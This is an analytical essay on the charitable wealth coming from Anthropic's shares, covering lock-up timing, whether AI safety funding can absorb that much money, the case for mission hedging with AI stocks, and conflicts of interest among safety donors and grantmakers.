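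Anthropic also has about 5,300 employees, many of them newly rich. If they donate shares, the company matches the gifts with its own Class N shares, which dilutes other shareholders' stakes. According to a comment on the EA Forum, some staff have pledged a large part of their equity to charities, but no public total exists. Weinberg, in *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, reported that the financial figures Anthropic showed to prospective investors included a non-cash expense connected with this giving. The company can record such an expense long before a charity has any cash.

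Many employees will probably use donor-advised funds. Anthropic works with Daffy, one of the firms that offer them. An American who gives shares to such a fund can usually avoid tax on the gain and claim a deduction immediately, then choose charities later. No federal law sets a deadline for paying the money out, so a donor could leave it there for years. The tax rules also encourage people to spread out their gifts, since a donor can normally deduct donated shares only up to 30% of their income in a given year.

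Separately, Anthropic has announced a Public Benefit Fund and would commit 5% of its shares to it if stockholders approved. Sataua valued those shares at about $50 billion at the last private price, which works out at about $70 billion at listing. Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) gives $100 billion, but assumes the company is worth $2 trillion. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) adds that the board may commit another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline.

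This fund probably won't be a major source of safety grants. Anthropic says it does its AI safety research in-house, and it cites help for workers displaced by AI as an example of what the fund might pay for. The fund is also a company wholly owned by Anthropic rather than an independent charity, so Anthropic controls the shares until it gives them away.

### Why the money has been slow to arrive

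When a company lists on a stock exchange, its existing shareholders normally agree not to sell for a set period, called a lock-up, because the price could collapse if they all sold at once. Anthropic chose to release these shares in stages. The table uses the dates and numbers in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) and values the shares at $83.

| Date | Shares released, at most | Value |
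|---|---|---|
| First day of trading, November 2026 | 315 million, for staff, former staff and non-founder directors | $26 billion |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million | $25 billion |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | $25 billion |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | $29 billion |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | $29 billion |
| Two trading days after the 2026 results | 1.7 billion | $141 billion |

The first release of shares excluded outside investors, so Tallinn probably could not have sold freely on the first day. Further releases follow each set of quarterly results. Pollard reports that many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. A search for large gifts in December 2026 would therefore find few, even if everyone at Anthropic planned to give generously.

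Staff had an earlier chance to raise cash in February 2026, when Anthropic let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares in a tender offer, in which investors buy shares from staff before a listing. According to Transformer, buyers struggled to find sellers because many employees thought the company was worth more than its price. Keeping their shares made these employees much richer but delayed their donations.

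The donations in public records are tiny by comparison. By March 2026, Anthropic's employees had given $401,250 to four political candidates who support regulating AI. The company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs such candidates. That $20 million was corporate money rather than a shareholder's profit, and all of these donations funded politics rather than safety research.

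Some of the money may never arrive. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But David Callahan, who edits Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer he expected Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually, because they would otherwise have little use for so much money. He also warned that very rich people often give modestly at first because they are busy. The founders run one of the world's largest companies, so a slow start seems likely even if they are sincere.

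### Can the field use this much money?

AI safety is still a small field. In early 2025, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that more than half of its philanthropic funding came from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team granted more than $140 million in 2025. The grantmaker also funds policy work, so $250 million to $500 million a year seems a reasonable guess for the whole field.

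AI safety funding from the new pools would exceed that amount even if the founders' pledge, the Public Benefit Fund and the OpenAI Foundation each paid out only 5% a year and spent only a tenth of the payout on safety.

| Pool | Value | 5% a year | A tenth of the yearly payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledge | $112 billion | $5.6 billion | $560 million |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $70 billion | $3.5 billion | $350 million |
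| OpenAI Foundation | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | $650 million |
| Total | $312 billion | $15.6 billion | $1.56 billion |

The field's funding would grow to between four and seven times its present size, not counting money from Tallinn, Moskovitz or Anthropic's staff. Tallinn could add $900 million a year by giving away 5% of his stake.

The most immediate obstacle is a shortage of people to choose the grants. Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving estimated that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. In late 2025 Coefficient had three grant investigators on its technical team, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises other large donors, had six people working on AI. Tyler John, another grantmaker, said he had seen good proposals rejected or delayed because nobody had time to assess them.

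Coefficient's recent growth suggests that the field can use more money. Its technical team tripled, and its grants rose from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. Hazell thought each dollar did about as much good as before. If so, the field had good projects in 2024 that went unfunded because it lacked the staff to find them. At $47 million each, 33 investigators could distribute the $1.56 billion in the table.

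That calculation is too optimistic. Hazell was judging his own employer's grants about a year after they were made, when few had produced results. Growth from $40 million to $140 million is also weak evidence about growth to $1.5 billion, because the best projects get money first. Safety research needs experienced leaders, who take years to train. Spending on some things, notably computing power for experiments, is easier to increase, so a well-funded field could give each researcher far more resources before it found many more researchers.

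More donors might still improve how the money is spent. Good Ventures has stopped funding several kinds of work, including that of many right-leaning think tanks and groups connected to the rationalist community, such as MIRI. Coefficient has estimated that the opportunities it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' last dollar spent on AI safety. Lobbying groups are especially short of money. Anthropic has ruled out using the Public Benefit Fund's shares for lobbying or political gifts, but this limit doesn't apply to individual employees.

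Some of the groups best placed to use the money will refuse it. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told Transformer that it takes no money from AI companies, their executives, or people it works with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, accepts money from large labs. If Anthropic's owners paid for an expansion of safety work, some kinds of work would therefore benefit more than others, even if the donors had no preference.

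A donor who expects charities to receive much more money later can respond by giving sooner. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project to detect new pandemics, made this argument in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025). Suppose other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and a donor has $200,000. If the donor splits the money evenly between the two years, the charity gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. Giving the second $100,000 this year instead raises this year's budget by 9% and lowers next year's by only 1%.

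If the good a charity does grows with the logarithm of its budget, so that each doubling adds the same benefit, the gain from giving early is

ln(1.2 / 1.1) ≈ 0.087,

while the loss next year is

ln(10.1 / 10) ≈ 0.010.

The early $100,000 does almost nine times as much good. It can fund the recruitment and training of people who will be ready when the larger sums arrive. The argument fails if those sums never come, although the donor would still have paid for a year of useful work.

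### The warning from FTX

Safety groups have prepared for a large influx of money before. When the FTX Future Fund opened in 2022, people left their jobs to start new organisations. After it collapsed, more groups were competing for about the same amount of money as before. One EA Forum commenter guessed that hundreds of people had made hard-to-reverse career decisions that they would not have made without FTX.

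Donations from Anthropic shares are safer from clawbacks than FTX's donations were, because Anthropic sells a real product and its employees earned their shares legitimately. Kaufman told Transformer that, unlike some FTX grantees, charities wouldn't have to return donations already made from those shares, even if the whole industry collapsed. Charities still can't rely on money that donors have only promised.

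The promises also depend on the same share price, Anthropic's. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs an animal welfare charity, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Having many funders protects charities less if those funders all own the same stock. A fall in Anthropic's shares would make Tallinn, the Moskovitz and Tuna non-profit, Polaris, the seven founders and thousands of staff poorer at once. The OpenAI Foundation would probably lose money too, since investors who lose faith in one leading lab may well doubt the other.

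Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed the next day at $88.30, a drop of 21%. The value of the founders' pledge fell from about $151 billion to $119 billion, and the difference is equal to more than 60 years of funding for the entire field at its present level. No charity had to lay off staff, because none had received any of the money. A group that had hired staff based on the opening price would have had to find a fifth of its budget elsewhere.

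## Should a safety donor own shares in AI companies?

Tallinn, Polaris Ventures and the non-profit that received Moskovitz and Tuna's stake must decide how long to keep their Anthropic shares. Other safety donors have been able to buy shares on the stock exchange since November 2026. The main strategic argument for owning them is mission hedging, which an economist first developed for foundations that fight problems such as smoking and pollution.

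### How mission hedging works

Most foundations either refuse to own shares in companies that harm their cause or ignore the conflict and invest for the best return. *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* (Roth Tran, 2017), a Federal Reserve working paper, proposes owning more of such a company than an ordinary investor would. For example, a foundation that fights lung cancer could buy extra tobacco shares. If smoking increases, the shares should rise, so the foundation has more money when there are more smokers to help. If smoking declines, the foundation loses money but also needs less of it.

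This works only if a dollar does more good when the problem is worse. Roth Tran gives two reasons why it might. The damage may accelerate, as when a species loses the last of its habitat. Or the charity's method may solve a fixed fraction of the problem. An advertising campaign that persuades one smoker in a hundred to quit helps twice as many people when there are twice as many smokers.

The general rule is that an asset is worth more to a donor when its return is high in the situations where an extra dollar does the most good. Let R be the amount that an invested dollar grows to, and V the good that each dollar then does. The expected good from investing one dollar is

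E[RV] = E[R] × E[V] + Cov(R, V).

The first term depends on the average return, which any investor would consider. The second term is the covariance, which is positive when R and V tend to be high at the same time. A large enough covariance can make up for a lower average return.

Suppose that fast and slow AI progress are equally likely. AI shares double a donor's money if progress is fast and lose 60% of it if progress is slow. A broad index fund gains 25% in both cases. A dollar spent on safety work does three units of good if progress is fast, because the work is more urgent then, and one unit if progress is slow.

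| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of $1 put into AI shares | $2.00 | $0.40 | $1.20 |
| Value of $1 put into the index fund | $1.25 | $1.25 | $1.25 |
| Good done by each safety dollar | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Good done by $1 put into AI shares | 6.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| Good done by $1 put into the index fund | 3.75 | 1.25 | 2.5 |

The AI shares do 28% more good than the index fund, although they earn less on average. In the formula, their average return contributes 1.2 × 2 = 2.4 units and the covariance adds 0.8.

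In *A generalized strategy of mission hedging*, the effective altruist writer Hauke Hillebrandt applied Roth Tran's idea to AI. He suggested that donors worried about AI could invest in the technology companies that might speed it up, and give the profits to groups that guard against its dangers. He thought AI might be the cause that suits mission hedging best. Roth Tran has been more cautious, and told the American Economic Association that mission hedging was "a specific strategy for specific foundations".

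### If the money comes too late

The result changes if fast progress leaves too little time to use the money. Suppose a safety dollar does only 0.5 units of good when progress is fast, because the important decisions come before a research group can hire anyone. The AI shares now yield (2.0 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1) / 2 = 0.7 units, compared with about 0.94 for the index fund. The covariance is now negative because the shares are worth more when each dollar does less good.

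Hillebrandt foresaw this difficulty. He described a possible inverted U, in which a donation's value rises as a problem gets worse and then falls once it is too late to act.

With these returns, the AI shares are the better choice if a dollar does at least 13% more good under fast progress than under slow progress. A donor who is unsure whether the money will arrive in time under fast progress can average the two cases, weighted by their probability. Suppose a dollar does three times as much good as it would under slow progress if it arrives in time, and half as much if it arrives late. The shares are then the better choice if the chance of arriving in time is at least about 25%.

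That chance depends partly on how AI develops. *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, an essay that uses data up to 2022, explains that hedging requires a "slow takeoff", in which AI companies become very profitable well before AI becomes dangerous. Paul Christiano expected this, but Yudkowsky did not. Anthropic has since become enormously valuable while safety researchers still have useful work to do, which supports the part of Christiano's view that matters to investors. But donors still need time to sell their shares, and charities need time to spend the proceeds.

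The same essay also tests a less favourable model, in which donors' money grows until transformative AI arrives and every dollar they spend has some chance of making that AI safe. In this model, fast progress gives the money less time to grow, and the essay found no reasonable inputs for which hedging beat ordinary investing.

### Do AI shares follow AI progress?

The historical link between AI shares and AI progress is much weaker than in the worked example, which assumes that the shares always rise when progress is fast. The 2022 essay compared semiconductor shares with AI systems' scores on standard tests and found a correlation of 0.17, where 1 would mean that the two always moved together. The correlation for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was 0.15. Semiconductor shares would therefore have been almost no better as a hedge than the whole market.

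*When to diversify?*, by the Total Portfolio Project, a non-profit that studies how philanthropists invest, shows how much this matters. It expresses the benefit of hedging as an extra yearly return, equal to

correlation × volatility of the investment × volatility of the good done per dollar.

If AI shares have a volatility of 25% a year, the good done per dollar has a volatility of 15%, and the correlation between the two is 0.3, hedging is worth about 1.1% a year. With a correlation of 0.17, it is worth about 0.6%. These are useful gains for a large foundation, but a donor could easily lose more by holding a badly diversified portfolio.

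The 2022 essay therefore argues that most safety donors should first diversify and then borrow to invest more, which would raise their expected return more than a hedge would. It gives a 70% probability that safety donors should not add a mission hedge. This advice may not suit donors who cannot borrow cheaply, and the essay concedes that they should probably hedge.

The data are also old. In 2022 the companies that did the most AI research, such as Google, earned most of their money from other products. Anthropic earns its money from AI, so its shares probably follow AI progress more closely than chip shares did. However, Anthropic could lose customers to OpenAI or Google even if AI overall advances quickly. Hillebrandt recommended spreading a hedge across several companies for this reason. A donor who owns only Anthropic shares is partly betting that Anthropic will beat its competitors.

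### New shares and existing shares

A young lab that sells new shares can spend the buyer's money on computing power and researchers, but it gets nothing when one investor buys existing shares from another. Hillebrandt warned that mission hedging can backfire when the shares are new, because an early investment may pay for harmful work that would not otherwise happen. Safety donors bought new shares in Anthropic's first two funding rounds, so they took the risk he had warned about, and their money may have sped up AI development.

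In its public offering, Anthropic sold about 1,103 million new shares at $83 each, while existing holders sold about 24 million (Anthropic, 2026). Of the $93.5 billion that buyers paid, $91.6 billion went to the company. Anthropic also raised $26 billion by selling new shares privately to seven technology companies. After fees, it expected to keep about $117 billion. Zinner reports that it could spend this money on computing power, among other things.

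A donor who bought $100 of shares in the offering therefore gave Anthropic about $98, before fees, while one who bought the same shares on the Nasdaq a day later gave it nothing. Since the listing, donors have been able to use Anthropic shares as a hedge without funding its research, as long as they don't buy in any later sale of new shares.

Trading existing shares can still affect a company indirectly. More demand increases the share price, which lets the company raise more money when it next sells shares and makes its employees' shares more valuable. The Total Portfolio Project estimates that each extra dollar invested in an average listed American company makes the company about three cents larger, and that the effect is smaller for the biggest companies. At three cents, a $10 million purchase would make Anthropic $300,000 larger.

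Selling has an equally small effect in the other direction. If Tallinn sold his whole $18 billion stake, Anthropic would, by the same estimate, shrink by at most about $540 million, or 0.03% of its value. Roth Tran cites a model in which environmentally minded investors' refusal to invest leads a polluting company to adopt cleaner technology only if they make up at least 20% of the investors in such companies. Safety donors own far too little of the AI industry to have that effect.

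Whether the early investors keep or sell their shares therefore has little direct effect on how fast Anthropic moves. They also have little reason to keep a large stake for its votes, since the founders can outvote them. Activism doesn't require a large stake either. Roth Tran noted that the rules at the time let anyone who had held $2,000 of a company's shares for a year submit a shareholder proposal. The best reason to keep the shares is what the investors could do with the money later.

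### Too much in one company

Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, argues in *Most donors get risk wrong* (2026) that people with AI wealth take enormous risks with the money they plan to give. He cites Hendrik Bessembinder's study of about 26,000 American shares since 1926, which found that most earned less over their lifetimes than short-term government debt and that 4% of the companies produced the market's entire net gain. Anthropic may well belong to that 4%, but its shares can still fall sharply. In July 2026, shares in chip and AI hardware companies lost more than $1 trillion in value.

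Supporters of mission hedging recommend much smaller positions than some safety donors hold. *A preliminary model of mission-correlated investing* suggests putting 5% to 20% of altruists' money into such assets, after adjusting for risk. *When to diversify?* describes 20% in AI shares as plausible for a donor who cares only about AI risk. Most of Tallinn's fortune appears to be in Anthropic, so mission hedging could justify keeping some of his stake but probably not all of it.

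Other donors' investments matter too, because a dollar does less good when a field already has plenty of money. In the earlier example, safety work is three times as urgent under fast progress. If the field's other donors hold only AI shares, and each doubling of the field's funding adds the same benefit, then the good done by an extra dollar is the urgency divided by the field's total funding, relative to today.

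| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency of safety work | 3 | 1 |
| Other donors' money, relative to today | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Good done by an extra dollar | 1.5 | 2.5 |

A new donor who buys AI shares can now expect (2.0 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 2.5) / 2 = 2.0 units of good for each dollar, compared with 2.5 from the index fund. The index fund is now the better choice, even though safety work is as urgent as before, because the other donors already have plenty of money if progress is fast and very little if it is slow.

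With these invented figures, the field as a whole still does best with about 69% of its money in AI shares and the rest in the index fund. A new donor should buy AI shares if the field holds less than that, and diversify if it holds more. The right percentage for the real field is unknown, but so many of its donors already depend on Anthropic's share price that a new donor has a strong reason to own something else.

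The greatest danger for these donors is a crash in AI shares that does not slow AI down. Investors might lose confidence in the companies' finances, for example, while researchers keep making the technology more powerful. Safety work would be as urgent as ever, but much of the money for it would be gone. Lewars similarly writes that a charitable dollar would be worth most just after a crash, when only donors who had diversified would still have money to give.

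The largest holders can reply that they could keep giving even after a severe crash. If Tallinn's stake lost 90% of its value, he would still have $1.8 billion, about 35 times what he gave in 2024. But the size of his stake is also a reason to sell some of it. If the shares doubled, he would struggle to spend another $18 billion well, so he would gain less than the dollar figures imply.

### How ownership looks to other people

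Owning shares in a company can look like approval of what it does. Roth Tran thought a foundation could deal with this by explaining that it held the shares for strategic reasons. She also found that 64% of American private foundations received no donations in 2011, so most had no outside donors who might object. In 2007 the Los Angeles Times criticised the Gates Foundation for owning shares in companies that worked against its mission, but the foundation kept its investment approach.

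By owning shares in AI companies, safety donors also risk losing credibility with the governments and researchers they need to persuade. Tallinn's call for a moratorium on training could sound hypocritical because he is one of Anthropic's largest investors. It could also sound more sincere, since a moratorium would probably cost him billions of dollars. Which impression people form may depend on whether he explains what he plans to do with the shares.

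A donor can make the purpose of an investment clearer by giving up any personal claim to the profits. A reply in *AI stocks could crash*, a discussion on the EA Forum, recommends holding AI shares through a donor-advised fund or private foundation. Moskovitz and Tuna have done something similar by moving their stake into a non-profit. Roth Tran suggests buying derivatives instead, such as stock options, whose value depends on a company's share price. A foundation could describe these as insurance and would not have to own shares in the company.

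Selling can also send a message. When the Rockefeller Brothers Fund decided to sell its fossil fuel investments, Roth Tran thought the decision mattered mainly because it might encourage others to follow. If Tallinn sold his Anthropic shares in protest, the sale would barely affect the company but would probably attract a lot of attention. But he could do this only once, and he would lose the hedge.

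### Selling now to pay for work now

In the first worked example, a dollar kept in AI shares is expected to do 3.2 units of good later. The donor should sell and give the money away now if a dollar given today would do more. Kaufman's case for early giving in his December 2025 essay, *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, suggests that it might, at least until Anthropic's staff can sell their shares. One commenter on the essay put the chance of a listing by the end of 2028 at 30%. Anthropic listed within a year, so donors who had waited for more certainty had little time left to give before its staff could sell.

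The best-known argument for waiting to donate comes from *Investing to give*, a report by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their donations. It compares giving $1 million to long-term causes immediately with investing the money for ten years and then giving it. It estimates a 70% chance that waiting does more good, and about nine times as much good on average. Most of that average comes from the possibility that researchers will discover much better ways to spend money. The estimates range from a tenth as much good as giving now to almost 40 times as much.

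That result only weakly supports keeping AI shares. Founders Pledge assumed that the donor would own index funds, and left out gifts that build a field's future capacity, such as funding to train grantmakers. It also warned that its advice becomes less reliable for budgets above $100 million, because donors that large affect how much good further gifts can do. Tallinn's stake is 180 times that amount. A ten-year wait also makes little sense for a donor who thinks AI could become dangerous sooner.

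Selling and giving are separate decisions. A donor who fears a crash but sees few good projects can sell the shares, put the money into an index fund and give it away over several years. Founders Pledge created the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests money to protect the long-term future, for patient donors of this kind. The fund opened with $1 million from its first supporters, according to Founders Pledge's *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund*.

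No major safety funder appears to have published a rule for when to hold or sell AI shares. *When to diversify?* reports that Open Philanthropy has mentioned considering such investments, but gives no details of a policy. Tallinn summarizes his approach as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on safety, without saying when he will sell.

His beliefs about AI imply a fairly short deadline for selling. Suppose he thought AI would become dangerous in five years and that charities needed two years to turn money into useful work. He would have to sell all his shares within three years, or about $6 billion a year at the present price. That is at least 12 times what the whole field probably spends in a year. Well before he finished selling, he would therefore have to start building the organisations that could use the money.

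## Does owning a stake bias a safety donor's decisions?

A donor who keeps Anthropic shares gets richer when Anthropic prospers, and may also have to decide whether to fund the company's critics or support a law that would slow it down. This is a conflict of interest, a situation in which a private interest might distort someone's judgement about a duty. The risk exists even if the person behaves perfectly. A judge who owns shares in a company should not hear its case, because nobody, including the judge, can be sure that the shares had no effect on the verdict. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* uses a similar definition, which also covers conflicts that outsiders merely perceive.

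Safety donors and their staff can have financial, personal and career conflicts of interest. A donor has a financial conflict if their wealth rises with a lab's value. Donors and staff have a personal conflict if their relatives, friends or housemates work at a lab. Grantmakers have a career conflict if they might later want a job at a lab, because they then have a reason to stay on good terms with it.

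### The ties between Open Philanthropy and the labs

The best-documented personal ties come from the $30 million grant to OpenAI, the charity that was also about to give Open Philanthropy's executive director, Karnofsky, a board seat. Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that Karnofsky lived in the same house as Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who were both OpenAI researchers and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela, who is now Anthropic's president.

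The advisers also influenced the case for the grant. Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers' views when it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted its criteria for a partnership. Their advice was probably sound, since both labs led the field, and Open Philanthropy also consulted other labs and safety groups. But some of its advisers worked for OpenAI, the recipient. Open Philanthropy saw the informal relationships as an advantage because it expected them to help it communicate with OpenAI.

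Both Amodeis became vice-presidents at OpenAI after Karnofsky joined its board. There is no public evidence that he influenced their promotions. Still, a director whose partner works for the company has a personal reason to avoid conflict with its managers.

Several other people have held positions at both the grantmaker and a lab or its governing body.

| Person | Role at Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving | Role at a lab or its governing body |
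|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Technical adviser in 2017 | OpenAI researcher; later co-founder and chief executive of Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | Technical adviser in 2017 | OpenAI researcher; Anthropic trustee until 2024; OpenAI Foundation director from 2026 |
| Holden Karnofsky | Co-founder and executive director | OpenAI director, 2017 to 2021; Anthropic employee from 2025 |
| Helen Toner | Former employee | OpenAI director, 2021 to 2023 |
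| Luke Muehlhauser | Employee | Anthropic director until 2024 at the latest |
| Joe Carlsmith | Researcher, 2019 to 2025 | Anthropic employee from November 2025 |
| Jacob Trefethen | Employee | Leads the OpenAI Foundation's work on preventing disease |

Karnofsky has had all three kinds of conflict. *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reported that he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy, and that the company had not announced the hire. He had already disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his wife, Daniela Amodei. Even if she honours the founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity, she would keep about $4 billion at the listing price.

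Karnofsky has argued that the measures he supports would mostly reduce that equity's value, if they affected it at all. According to Transformer, he later led the February 2026 rewrite of the scaling policy, in which Anthropic dropped its commitment to hold back unilaterally. That decision counts against his argument, but it is weak evidence of how he behaved as a grantmaker because he was an Anthropic employee by then.

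The prospect of a job at a lab can create a conflict of interest long before anyone moves. One commenter on the forum LessWrong put Anthropic's pay offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year, far more than most charities pay. A grantmaker who hopes for such an offer might hesitate to fund a campaign against the company. But labs need staff who understand the dangers of AI, and many of those people have worked for safety funders. Forbidding them to join labs would leave the labs with fewer employees who worry about safety.

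### The argument over Carlsmith's equity

Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, gives the most candid public account of moving from a safety funder to an AI lab. He had led a team at Open Philanthropy that studied how soon advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. At Anthropic, he was to help design the written description of Claude's character and values.

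Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he saw at least a 10% chance that the kind of technology it was building would destroy humanity's future. He thought that no lab had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. But he judged that Anthropic probably did more good than harm, though he was less sure of this than he wanted to be. He reasoned that a leading lab can study the most capable models, share evidence of danger and set an example for its industry.

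He listed ways the job might distort his views, including his salary, his equity and working among colleagues who think alike. To limit these effects, he planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see his shares fall. He also agreed with Anthropic that he needed its approval only to write about his own work there, and could publish anything else if he made clear that he was speaking for himself.

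One reader replied that these precautions missed the most basic one, which is that someone whose work might show that further training is unsafe should not stand to lose a huge sum by reaching that conclusion. Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real but kept the equity for the time being, because of what it would let him donate and because he also valued financial security, freedom and help for his family. He said he might give it up later if his role or his understanding changed.

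An Anthropic employee who joined the discussion said that their equity hardly affected their decisions. They regularly argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and could not recall thinking about their shares while doing so. Another reader pointed out that people do not notice everything that influences them, so not noticing a bias is poor evidence that it is absent. The employee agreed that outsiders had no strong reason to be convinced, but thought that friends, status and a secure job were much bigger sources of bias than money.

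If the employee is right about friends and status, giving up equity would solve only a small part of the problem. It would still be worth doing for people who judge whether a model is safe, because outsiders can verify whether someone owns shares but not whether they think independently. But Carlsmith noted that if only safety staff went without equity, and got nothing in its place, safety jobs would become less attractive than jobs making models more capable. Replacing the equity with cash of equal value would avoid this.

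Large investors have more reason than employees to be cautious about owning a stake. A safety researcher who refuses equity may lose much of their income, whereas Tallinn and Moskovitz were rich before Anthropic existed. They also decide which outside groups can afford to examine the company.

### How bias could affect grants

Bias can greatly change a foundation's grants even if no one knowingly rejects a good proposal. Suppose a foundation scores proposals out of 100 and funds those that get at least 70, and that fair scores for proposals from a lab's critics would be spread evenly between 50 and 80. A third of these proposals should then be funded. If the grantmakers unconsciously mark them down by five points, only those with a fair score of at least 75 are funded, which is a sixth. The critics lose half their funding, though the error is too small to notice in any single decision.

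Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI. She told forum readers that Open Philanthropy would not fund her group "for political reasons". Transformer reported that she has also accused the grantmaker of turning her down "because they serve Anthropic's interests".

Elmore has not published evidence of the grantmaker's motives, and there are other explanations. In *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, published in December 2020, Open Philanthropy said one reason it avoided many policy goals was that it could not tell whether reaching them would do good or harm in the long run. The same doubt applies to a pause, which might give researchers more time or let less careful developers catch up. Moskovitz had not yet invested in Anthropic, so his shares cannot have caused this reasoning. The personal ties could have, because Karnofsky had already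 been on OpenAI's board for more than three years.

Grantmakers' backgrounds may also affect their decisions. One critic of AI safety funding counted about four research-minded people for every political advocate on the field's grantmaking teams. Such teams would probably favour research papers over protests even if none of their donors owned shares in AI labs. An Open Philanthropy staff member has also pointed out that the organisation turns down the vast majority of opportunities, so the reason can't be inferred from a rejection alone. This also makes it hard to tell from a funder's rejections whether it is biased.

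Bias could also affect which safety policies get support. Transformer quotes Karnofsky arguing for ways to help companies do more "risk-reducing things that don't slow them down". Critics call this motivated reasoning because this kind of safety work burdens Anthropic least. The approach also makes sense if labs will refuse to slow down, as some people believe, so his motive can't be inferred from the recommendation alone.

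Grantees may censor themselves without any pressure from a donor. A group that hopes for money from Anthropic's shareholders might soften a report or choose a different lab to criticise. In a fundraising appeal, Elmore wrote that several people in the field had told her they were afraid, and that AI safety was often at the mercy of industry. Her account is second-hand, she did not name the people, and she was competing for the same money. But direct evidence of self-censorship is scarce because people who censor themselves have the same reason not to admit it.

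At least one grantee has been willing to embarrass its funder. *Transformer*, whose main funder is Coefficient, printed Elmore's accusation against Coefficient, disclosed the funding in the same article and asked whether Anthropic's money would produce groupthink. A small news outlet can do this more easily than a research group that depends on a lab for access to its models.

### What Tallinn's grants show

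Tallinn's grants are a better test because he publishes them. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists most of the $34.3 million that twelve advisers recommended he give in 2025. The table shows the groups whose work is likely to cause trouble for frontier labs. Tallinn promised part of the money only to match other people's donations.

| Group | What it does | Amount recommended | Part that depends on matching gifts |
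|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Campaigns for an international halt to building superintelligence | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 |
| Encode | Campaigns for AI laws and opposed OpenAI's restructuring | $516,000 | None |
| AI Lab Watch | Tracks and criticises labs' safety practices | $371,000 | None |
| OAISIS | Helps insiders at AI companies who want to report dangers | $251,000 | None |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Uses the law to press for safer technology | $150,000 | $50,000 |

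These five groups account for about $2.9 million, or 8% of the round. Nobody can know what percentage an unbiased donor would have chosen, but the list is hard to reconcile with the idea that Tallinn protects his investment. AI Lab Watch had argued that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust might be powerless, and MIRI wants to stop the whole industry. PauseAI US is not on the list, though it is unclear whether it applied.

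Tallinn's call for a moratorium on training is further evidence that his shares have not stopped him from speaking out. He would let companies keep using existing models, which weakens this evidence a little, because Anthropic could go on selling Claude while its rivals were unable to overtake it. But much of Anthropic's value depends on investors' belief that it will build far better models, so Tallinn would probably still lose a lot of money.

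Moskovitz has also spoken against his financial interest. He told The New York Times that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing", in a statement reproduced by Matrice Jacobine. He said this on the day of the listing, long after he had given up any personal profit from the shares. Elmore says Open Philanthropy had rejected the idea of a pause almost three years earlier. The statement therefore doesn't settle whether his investment affected that decision.

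Two grantees' rules against AI industry money do not, as published, exclude outside investors. METR bans money from AI companies and their executives, and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which publishes *Transformer*, refuses money from frontier labs and their employees. Tallinn's advisers recommended $548,000 for METR and $783,000 for Tarbell in 2025, although his Anthropic stake is larger than almost any employee's.

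### What medicine can teach

Medicine has much better evidence of how funding affects research. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues published a Cochrane review that pooled research comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. The sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often. The usual checks of study quality did not explain the difference, so it probably came partly from subtler choices, such as what to compare a drug with and which results to emphasise.

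Safety donors are only loosely comparable to drug companies that sponsor trials. A drug company pays for tests of its own product, whereas most of the groups Tallinn and Moskovitz fund do not test Anthropic's models. Researchers can also compare hundreds of similar drug trials, but nobody has a matched set of AI safety grants from donors with and without shares. Companies may sponsor trials of drugs they already have good reason to think will work, which would explain part of the difference between their results and those of other trials without any bias.

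Even so, the review suggests where to look for bias. An evaluator that depends on a lab's shareholders might choose an easier test or describe a worrying result more gently, though it is unlikely to invent results. Outsiders could check for this if evaluators published their test plans in advance, as medical researchers often do.

### Political attacks on the donors

Opponents of AI regulation have used these ties as a political argument. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Regulatory capture means an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in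 many areas.

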